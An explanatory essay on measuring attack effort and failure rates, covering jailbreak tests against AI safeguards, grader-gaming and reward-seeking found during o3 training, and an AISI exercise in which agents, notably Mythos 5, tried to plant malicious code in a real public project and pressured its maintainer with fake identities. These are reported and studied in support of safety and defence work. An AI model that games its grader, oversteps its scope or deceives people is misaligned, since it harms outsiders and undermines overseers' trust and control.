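The formula does not show how many steps an attack on the actual standards would take, because the *O* leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified. Both standards use *n* = 256. With logarithms to base 2, a constant of 1 would mean about 2⁶⁴ steps, which would be alarming, while a constant of 16 would mean 2¹⁰²⁴. The panel estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would require far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the new method outperforms earlier ones only when *n* is extremely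 large.

NIST (2026) announced three days later that it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. The panel also recommended continuing to adopt them, since a much smaller quantum computer would break the older systems they replace. But it thought it reasonable to expect a better attack soon, and did not know whether one would make the standards easier to break. So it advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods based on different mathematics, and build systems in which any single method is easy to replace. Ryan thought that hurriedly changing keys or methods, which could introduce a mistake, was more dangerous than the attack itself.

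Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure that the standards use. The panel counted this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. Valsorda (2026) argued similarly in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the published attack should increase confidence in the two standards, because AI companies had evidently been looking for weaknesses and this was the best they had found.

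This argument depends on how hard people looked for attacks and whether they published everything they found. The panel asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they devoted to each. Some of that information is certainly missing for other kinds of cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies had privately told the US government about discoveries affecting some systems now in use. Officials did not consider these an immediate and widespread threat, but outsiders cannot check how much effort an attack takes if they have not seen it.

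### A fortyfold difference between two AI models

A cryptographer can often calculate how much work an attack takes by counting its steps. Nobody can do this for the safeguards on a language model, so testers have to measure the effort people put into breaking them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with the leading AI companies, describes two years of such tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, so the claim that no universal jailbreak exists is false for all of these systems.

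The effort required varied widely, however. The report compares two models released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. Breaking the first took an expert ten minutes, and breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both attacks drew out answers at similar rates, so the second model, once broken, was not much safer than the first.

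Part of the difference comes from the kind of work involved. The expert broke the first model in ten minutes by finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, but spent most of the seven hours on the second model inventing a new one. If the new jailbreak became public, reusing it might also take ten minutes. Each figure comes from a single test, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

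The figures are also for one of the most heavily defended subjects. The same model was often much easier to break on other subjects, and simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and across the models in a public competition, general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards. A single figure for the effort needed to break a model can therefore be badly misleading if it is given without the subject and the kind of attacker.

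### The public test of Constitutional Classifiers

The Institute mentions Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, among other safeguards, in connection with this progress. They screen a language model's inputs and outputs, and Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first organised test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. If the hazard rate is constant, which is doubtful, the calculation above supports an average of at least about 1,000 hours to find one.

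The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. In February 2025 Anthropic put a revised version online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight forbidden questions. According to the company, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total trying. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

When Anthropic opened the test, it wrote that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, but that the few that got through would take far more effort to find. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is consistent with that claim, though it refutes the stronger claim that the classifiers were unbreakable. The result does not show how much harder the classifiers made the task. Measuring that would require a similar crowd to attack the same model without them.

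No one had to spend 3,700 hours to find the universal jailbreak. The participants averaged about 11 hours each, and nobody could have spent more than the 168 hours in a week. Littlewood and colleagues had anticipated this difference between how attackers and owners see effort. An attacker cares about her own effort, while the owner of a popular system faces the combined effort of everyone who attacks it. If 10,000 people each spend only an hour attacking a public model, the owner has to withstand 10,000 hours of attacks.

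The most successful attack in Cunningham and colleagues' later test took one person 100 hours. Because that is one person's time, comparing it with the crowd's combined 3,700 hours doesn't show which version was stronger. The two tests also differed in who took part and how they were paid.

### When the price collapses

The main objection to grading by effort is that testers measure it before a break, and it may be far lower afterwards. If discovering an attack costs *F*, each use costs *c*, and attackers use it *k* times, the average cost per use is

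$$\frac{F}{k} + c$$

Suppose the jailbreak that took seven hours to develop takes ten minutes to apply. If its discoverer shares it and it is used 100 times in total, the average time per use, including development, falls to about 14 minutes. The second model's advantage over the first then shrinks from a factor of forty to about 1.4.

Littlewood and colleagues allowed for this by defining effort to breach as the effort needed for the first breach through any particular weakness. An effort figure is therefore most useful when the developer can fix the weakness quickly, before *k* becomes large. The developer of a hosted model can do that, and the next attacker then has to find a new weakness. The Institute points out that if anyone can download a model, later patches can't reach the copies already in circulation.

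Automation can also reduce the effort needed to discover an attack. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which presents the first fully automated method to develop universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, a commercial safeguard that had withstood thousands of hours of attack by people. The method also succeeded against the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. A safety claim based on the hours that human experts need would then have been out of date, even if those hours had been measured correctly.

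While the automated attack was searching, the classifiers flagged many of its queries. The Institute concluded that developers cannot rely on judging each conversation separately and should also monitor for suspicious patterns across conversations. If a developer suspends accounts that set off many flags, an attacker needs a supply of new accounts and runs a greater risk of discovery. The difficulty of a break would then depend less on the labour of human experts than on how many flagged queries an attacker can send without being caught.

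More capable AI could further reduce the time and money needed to find an attack. Anthropic says finding the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and $100,000, after human reviewers had missed it for two years. The person supervising the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Anthropic also writes that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Any estimate of the effort behind an attack should therefore include the date and the tools the attackers had. NIST now wants cryptographers to revise their projections for older encryption, citing the rapid improvement of AI as an analytic tool.

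Cryptographic schemes can better withstand such a fall because they start with an enormous margin. If a scheme should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, an attack a million times faster still needs about 2¹⁰⁸, which is out of reach. An AI safeguard that takes seven hours to break has no comparable margin. A tool that made the expert 40 times faster would bring the time back to about ten minutes. Safety cases and rules that set a minimum effort for attackers have the same weakness, unless the developer repeats the measurement as attack tools improve.

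A temporary obstacle can still be useful. The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare other defences. No safeguard on a single model can extend the delay indefinitely, because the cost of building another model with the same abilities keeps falling, and that model's developer may not protect it as well.

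## Which reading fits failures that nobody is aiming for?

Attack effort is only a useful measure if somebody is attacking. Many AI failures involve no attacker, yet people who worry about them often assume the worst, as security researchers do. Shlegeris (2021) argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people make worst-case assumptions for several reasons and often confuse those reasons. He had recently noticed himself confusing two of them.

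### An opponent or a bad draw

One reason to assume the worst case is that an opponent is looking for it. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people who check every action proposed by an AI with harmful aims. The AI will probably think of something harmful that they miss. Only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, but that doesn't protect them, because the AI is searching for those actions.

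Another reason is that most of the possible outcomes may be bad, even if nobody is choosing among them with bad intent. Shlegeris takes his example from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in which Hubinger and colleagues argue that training has more ways to produce a deceptive model than a reliably aligned one, meaning one that does what its developers intend. Developers train models by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score. This procedure isn't designed to produce harmful models. If half of the models it might produce were aligned, Shlegeris writes, humanity would have a 50 percent chance of surviving. If an opponent could choose among the same models, the aligned half would offer no protection.

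For harmful models that training might produce, he concludes, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". But if training does produce one, that model may look for ways past the safeguards, and the people in charge then have an opponent. The overall risk therefore has two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{training produces a harmful model}) \times P(\text{it gets past the safeguards} \mid \text{harmful})$$

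The average-case reading suits the chance that training produces a harmful model, and the worst-case reading suits the chance that such a model gets past the safeguards. Suppose these chances are 2 percent and 90 percent, for a total risk of 1.8 percent. Training that produces harmful models half as often would cut the total risk to 0.9 percent. Blocking half of the known ways past the safeguards may barely lower the 90 percent, because the model can use one of the others.

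Both sides of the usual argument about constructed failures may be right. A model built to defeat a test is evidence about the second factor, while the critics' usual objection is about the first.

### Worst-case assumptions that are not forecasts

Shlegeris's other reasons are mostly about where to spend effort. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. AI researchers can similarly develop a method on the assumption that nobody can inspect a model's internal workings, simply because they want a method that doesn't depend on inspection.

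Researchers may also want to work on the scenarios where their efforts make the most difference. Suppose the probability *P* of a good outcome follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises with the amount of safety progress *x*. Then

$$\frac{dP}{dx} = P(1-P)$$

An extra unit of progress adds most when *P* is one half, and about 25 times less when *P* is 1 or 99 percent. An optimist should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than expected, and a pessimist on scenarios that are better than expected, because the outcome in those scenarios is still in doubt.

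Another reason, which Shlegeris calls "Murphyjitsu", is that many unlikely problems can add up. He doesn't think a terrorist is very likely to join the people who label an AI's training data and poison the data. But he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible, and that some people should work on preventing them. If each independently had a 0.5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39 percent.

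He also mentions the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. Unlike the arguments about effort, this is a reason to expect worse outcomes.

When someone calls a counterexample far-fetched, the right answer depends on which of these reasons applies. If an opponent is searching for such cases, their rarity gives little protection. If the failure would have to come up by chance, it is fair to ask how often that would happen. A researcher looking only for a method that works in every condition can agree that the case is unlikely and still want to solve it.

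### Does machine learning have an adversary?

Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose and others argue that intuitions from computer security transfer badly to machine learning. Security is hard because attackers try to make defences fail, and gradient descent involves no such attacker. Training could produce a model that acts as an opponent, but on this view, people who expect that have to show that it is likely.

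Critics reply that a powerful search creates adversarial conditions without an enemy. Every safeguard depends on assumptions, for example that the training data contain nothing harmful. Such an assumption may be false even if nobody tries to break it, and a system built to learn about the world gets better at discovering that. If a developer deleted all the dangerous material on some subject from the training data, a sufficiently capable model might infer the missing material from the gap. The developer would then be safer with a less capable model, much as a defender is safer with a less capable opponent.

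This reply is incomplete because a model could work out the missing material and never use it. A false assumption leads to failure more reliably when something selects for the failure. Suppose an automated checker scores plans, and one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets the highest score. A system that submits one plan at random will submit a harmful one once in 10,000 times. A system that compares 50,000 plans and submits the highest-scoring one will submit a harmful one more than 99 percent of the time. The checker has the same flaw in both cases, and neither system is trying to do harm.

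The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard a given system searches for outputs that pass an imperfect check. When it searches little, Pope and Belrose have the stronger argument, and the frequency of a flaw in the check is a reasonable guide to the risk. The critics are right that the flaw's existence matters more than its frequency when the system searches a lot.

### How training can make a rare flaw common

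Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, is a search of this kind. The automated process that does the scoring is called a grader. Suppose a model can solve a set of programming tasks honestly half the time, and a trick that fools the grader always earns full marks. The model initially uses the trick in one attempt out of 10,000. In a simplified version of training, each round makes a behaviour more or less common in proportion to its average reward. The odds that the model uses the trick after *t* rounds are then

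$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_0 \times \left(\frac{\text{reward for the trick}}{\text{average reward for honest work}}\right)^t$$

Here the odds that the model uses the trick double every round. It uses the trick in about 9 percent of attempts after 10 rounds, 62 percent after 14 and 99 percent after 20.

The trick's original frequency still matters at the start, because training can only reward what the model does. There is about a 90 percent chance that the trick never comes up in 1,000 attempts, but it almost certainly will in 100,000. A failure rate measured before training can therefore help predict whether the model will find a flaw during training, but it is a poor guide to how often the trained model will exploit it.

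A model may also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is a more general habit than a single trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The team ran this test on early and late versions of OpenAI's model o3, taken from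 a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the size of the trend varied. Training made little difference when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader.

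Højmark and colleagues think training favours this habit because following the grader's preferences scores well in many tasks. In another experiment, they compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points and the cheating version by 86. Training that rewards one kind of cheating may therefore make a model follow graders more generally.

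The study measured a general tendency and did not track one rare flaw as it spread. Its figures for o3 are also weak evidence about the released model, which had safety training. Still, the results suggest that a developer should treat a known flaw in a grader according to how the grader is used. If it only measures finished models, and nobody uses its scores to choose or train a model, its error rate matters. If a model is still being trained against it, a single confirmed flaw is a reason to fix the grader, however rarely the model exploits that flaw now.

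### Do models fail at random or consistently?

A process that rewards a flaw should produce the same failure again and again. Other failures may be closer to random, and asking the model to try again may fix them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, measured how much of each kind there was. They divided a model's error into two parts:

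$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

For example, two coding models could each fail 10 percent of their attempts at a set of ten software tests. The first passes each test 90 percent of the time. On every test, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The second always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth, so it has no variance and its error-incoherence is 0. If the first model fails a test, it would probably pass on a second attempt, whereas the second model would certainly fail the same test again.

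The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and, in software tasks, with the number of actions it took. When the team split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate. The rise with reasoning length was therefore not only due to harder questions leading to longer reasoning.

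Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that as AI takes on harder tasks, its failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, failure rates would describe many of these failures well, and combining several attempts would help. The team found that combining attempts reduced incoherence.

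Error-incoherence, however, measures the share of error that is random, not the amount of harm. A model could make fewer errors overall, most of them random, and still have one consistent and dangerous fault. The method also needs a known right answer, which a long, open-ended task may not have. The tested models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for agents in late 2026.

### An agent attacks outsiders

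In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked AI agents to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran this hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

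In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

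The incident showed that this behaviour was possible under those conditions, though AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. One case was still enough to refute an assumption behind the exercise. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

The incident's numbers don't provide a reliable failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21 percent. But those runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. All the runs also came from a single evaluation.

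### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then examined whether the worst case was a fluke. They restarted the task from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, this time with a simulated internet. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work, with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

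With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still continued it in three of 25. But when the team asked it directly, about four additions were enough on average for it to say more than half the time that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. A test that only asked the model questions would therefore have been misleading about what it would do.

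This failure was far more consistent than the "hot mess" results might suggest, probably partly because the replays all began after Mythos 5 had decided to attack. In its original runs, it broke the rules about a fifth of the time. An agent may form a dangerous plan only occasionally and then follow it reliably.

Its mistakes also supported one conclusion, that the maintainer was simulated. The team listed 15 kinds of invalid argument for this and found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning, sound or not, that let a model finish its task. That would be optimisation pressure of the kind described above, but the team had no details of the training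 and calls its evidence relatively indirect.

### What the simulations added

To find out how widespread the behaviour was, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Most began with a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. In Järviniemi and colleagues' results for eight models, the most serious stage was an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery | Main reason it gave when it held back |
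|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |

These rates show that the July attack was not unique to one model or one exercise. GPT-6 Astra came out after the incident, and AISI had tested it before its release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in those earlier tests, GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

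AISI also used repeated simulations to test a remedy. The team took the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to break the rules and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. On the average-case reading, this is a large improvement for one added sentence. The remaining attacks also show that a clear instruction is not enough to prevent them all.

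The incident could not have provided either result, but the rates also have limits. AISI designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and ran them without the developers' classifiers, so 32 percent should not be used to estimate how often GPT-6 Astra does this in tasks for customers. In 89 percent of its runs, the model also described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning, and it may behave differently when it takes them to be real.

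A low rate can be misleading too. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning for holding back was mainly about practical obstacles, such as difficulty setting up an account. It might attack more often if those obstacles disappeared. The newer Anthropic models mostly held back because they considered the attack harmful or out of scope. But they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so AISI could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

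A developer has to search its records to find a rate closer to ordinary use. After separate incidents of its own, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. That rate is about one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts, assuming the review missed nothing. But all four incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, so the rate in those evaluations must have been much higher than the average across all the flagged transcripts.

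### When an accident still calls for worst-case treatment

Even when nobody is aiming for a failure, its average rate can be the wrong basis for a decision, for example when the harm is irreversible. If an agent destroys the only copy of a hospital's records, later successes won't restore them, whereas a company whose chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours can apologise, count the errors and improve the system.

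For irreversible harm, the important number is the chance that it ever happens. If people use a system a million times a day, the failure rate per use must be below about one in 36 billion to keep the chance of even one irreversible failure in a year below 1 percent. Testing can't feasibly demonstrate such a rate, for the same reason that it can't demonstrate the reliability required of civil aircraft. The operator therefore has to assume that the failure can happen and limit what the system can damage, for instance by keeping backups it cannot reach. AISI (2026) took this approach after its incident, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

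The other case is a fault shared by many copies. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing each day. If they fail independently, about 100 will fail each day, and the number will rarely fall outside 70 to 130. If instead they all share a fault triggered by a condition that arises on one day in 100, the average is still 100 failures a day. But on most days none fail, and on the day the condition arises all 10,000 fail together, which would overwhelm a repair team sized for the average.

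Copies of an AI model are especially likely to fail together because they have identical parameters, so an input that makes one fail will often make the others fail too. An operator who finds such a fault in one copy should plan for it to appear in all of them, as European regulators did with the Airbus A320's flight-control computers. Running several different models can reduce the danger, but only to the extent that they fail on different inputs.

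## Do failure probabilities make sense against an opponent who chooses?

An engineer can estimate how often a fault will cause trouble because the fault does not react to the estimate, but an attacker might. Between 2006 and 2011, terrorism analysts debated whether it makes sense to assign a probability to an attacker's decision, and much of what they said applies to people who misuse AI.

### A reactor method applied to terrorists

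In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment that ranked 28 disease agents by the risk of their use in a terrorist attack. Dozens of weapons experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and obtaining it. This method, probabilistic risk assessment, came from the study of nuclear reactor accidents.

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the department's assessment, partly for how it modelled terrorists. Five members of the review committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), illustrated the problem in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have assigned small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and planes as its weapon.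 Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But al-Qaeda chose the target and weapon that best served its aims rather than picking them at random.

The analogy is not conclusive. Suppose terrorists about to attack have 1,000 equally likely plans, each of which would kill 3,000 people. Each plan contributes three expected deaths, but together they contribute 3,000, so an analyst who adds up every plan has not understated the total. The more serious mistake is how the analyst divides that total among the plans, since the attacker will look for the best one. The committee therefore wanted models that predict what a terrorist would choose, instead of models that need the probability of each plan as an input.

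Ezell and colleagues defended the older method in 2010. They treated the expected consequences of terrorism as a useful first indicator of risk, and calculated them as

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{consequence}$$

If an attack has a 10 percent chance of happening and a 30 percent chance of succeeding, and success would kill 1,000 people, the risk is 30 expected deaths. Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, so there is "no fundamental difference" between judging a terrorist's decision and judging a natural hazard. Many Bayesian statisticians would agree that a probability can describe uncertainty about a person's choice as well as about a storm.

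### When the attacker knows the estimate

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker may act on the analysis itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult, so he carries out the third. Ranking the top two attacks as most likely has therefore reduced their probability to zero.

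A different attacker, unsure what will work, might try whichever attack the experts think is most likely to succeed. Their ranking would then be self-fulfilling, even if they had chosen it at random.

Keeping the analysis secret would prevent both problems, but the formula would still leave out the attacker's patience, which affects the probability of success along with the defence. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until his chance of success is at least *p*. Suppose that chance takes a random value between 0 and 100 percent each day, with all values equally likely. An attacker who acts on the first day it reaches 50 percent waits two days on average and succeeds 75 percent of the time. One who holds out for 90 percent waits ten days on average and succeeds 95 percent of the time.

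### Two plans and some research

Brown and Cox's main example works even if the attacker never sees the analysis. He can carry out plan A or plan B, but not both. Both sides know that A has a 30 percent chance of success and B has 60 percent. A successful attack would kill a million people if the defender did nothing.

The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split it between the two, which cuts the deaths from each plan to 200,000. Under the ordinary analysis, the attacker will choose B because it is twice as likely to work, so the defender should spend everything on B.

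Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that he learns it will. He then carries out B and succeeds. There is a 40 percent chance that he learns it will fail, in which case he tries A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. Defending only against B saves 900,000 lives when he uses B and none when he uses A:

$$0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000$$

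Splitting the budget saves 800,000 lives whenever either plan succeeds:

$$0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 480{,}000 + 96{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

So splitting saves 36,000 more lives on average, although every probability in the ordinary analysis was correct when the defender used it. The mistake was to assume that the attacker would decide with the same information as the defender.

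The ordinary analysis is right if research can't change the attacker's choice. Suppose it can only move his estimate for B to 40 or 80 percent, and his estimate for A to 25 or 35 percent. His lowest estimate for B is still higher than his highest for A, so he always chooses B. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for a split budget.

A third possibility is that the attacker can find out whether each plan will work. Brown and Cox assume that he prefers A if both would succeed, and he calls off the attack if neither would. The expected deaths in all three cases follow from their figures:

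| What the attacker can learn | Chance that he tries A | Chance that he tries B | Expected deaths if the defender protects only against B | Expected deaths if the defender splits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little to change his choice | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

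Brown and Cox call the last case the least risky for the defender because there is a 28 percent chance of no attack. The expected deaths do not support this. An attack succeeds 72 percent of the time in both the second and third cases, so the extra research only helps the attacker avoid some failed attacks. A defender who had protected only against B would lose the most lives in the third case.

### What past attacks can hide

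Records of earlier attacks may not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender knows how often two types of attack have succeeded, but not who carried them out:

| Attackers | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

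Both groups succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A has the higher overall success rate, and so looks more dangerous, only because skilled attackers mostly used it. If the defender blocks type A and the attackers switch to type B, more of their attacks will succeed. An AI company could misread its own records in the same way. A low success rate for some kind of forbidden request may mean that the safeguard is strong, or that few skilled people have tried that kind of request yet.

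Ezell objected in a letter that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they do not have, and that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim.

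That is the worst-case reading of a counterexample, applied to a method of analysis instead of a safeguard. The two-plan example refutes the claim that the ordinary method is valid for terrorism in general, but it does not show how often the method has misdirected real spending. In the first row of the two-plan table, the method gives the right answer.

### Concentrating a defence or spreading it

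*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best ways to divide a limited budget among sites when each unit of spending reduces the damage by a fixed amount. If chance decides which site is hit, the defender should concentrate spending on the sites where it does the most good. If an opponent decides, the defender should spread the budget to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to risk.

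A made-up example shows why the answers differ. A developer has ten weeks to improve two filters, one for English and one for Swahili. Each filter misses half of the harmful requests in its language, and each week spent on a filter lowers its miss rate by two percentage points. Eighty percent of harmful requests are in English.

| Weeks on English and Swahili | Miss rate if users keep to their usual language | Miss rate if an attacker picks the weaker filter |
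|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 34% | 50% |
| 8 and 2 | 36.4% | 46% |
| 5 and 5 | 40% | 40% |

The first policy is the best against users who do not choose a language to get past the filter, and the worst against an attacker who does. Dividing the weeks in proportion to traffic is second best in both columns. A developer who faces both kinds of user must decide how much extra ordinary misuse to accept for better protection against the attacker.

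The attacker may also respond by changing how hard he tries. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, use a mathematical model to show that a stronger defence may lead an attacker to give up because attacking has become less worthwhile, or to work harder to make up for his lower chance of success. A developer who improves a filter therefore cannot assume that the number of serious attempts will stay the same. Zhuang and Bier intend their model for qualitative insights like this one, not for specific decisions, because its inputs are hard to estimate.

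### Preparing for the worst plausible probabilities

If the defender does not know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation. The defender lists the sets of attack probabilities that fit what she knows, works out the expected loss for each, and chooses the defence whose largest expected loss is smallest. In symbols,

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{\pi \in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{loss}(d)]$$

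where *d* is the defence, *π* is a set of attack probabilities and *U* contains all the sets that the defender considers plausible.

In the two-plan example, the three rows of the table make up *U*. Defending only against B could lead to 342,000 expected deaths, and defending only against A to 612,000. Splitting the budget never leads to more than 144,000, so it is the robust choice.

This approach falls between the two readings of a counterexample. The defender still uses probabilities, as in the average-case reading, but prepares for the worst of several sets of them. The result depends on what *U* includes, much as a security claim depends on its threat model. If the defender is certain that research can't help the attacker, only the first row remains and the ordinary recommendation applies again.

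If the attacker has no useful information, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending only against B. If he can learn whether B will work, it leads to 36,000 fewer. A defender who thinks these are the only two possibilities should split the budget if she thinks the second has more than a 62.5 percent chance. Robust optimisation doesn't use that probability, which makes sense only if she has no good way to estimate it.

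### Modelling the opponent's decision

Adversarial risk analysis tries to estimate it. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, present the method as an alternative to game theory, which they criticise for assuming that an opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. This leads to expensive defences, they argue, although opponents are often less ruthless and less calculating than that. Banks had served on the committee that criticised the 2006 assessment, so he was not defending the older method. His approach keeps probabilities for the attacker's actions but derives them from a model of his decision:

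1. The defender describes her uncertainty about what the attacker wants, what he believes and what he can do.
2. She simulates many attackers that fit this description, and works out the best action for each.
3. The share of simulated attackers who choose an action becomes her probability for that action.
4. She chooses the defence with the best expected result for her.

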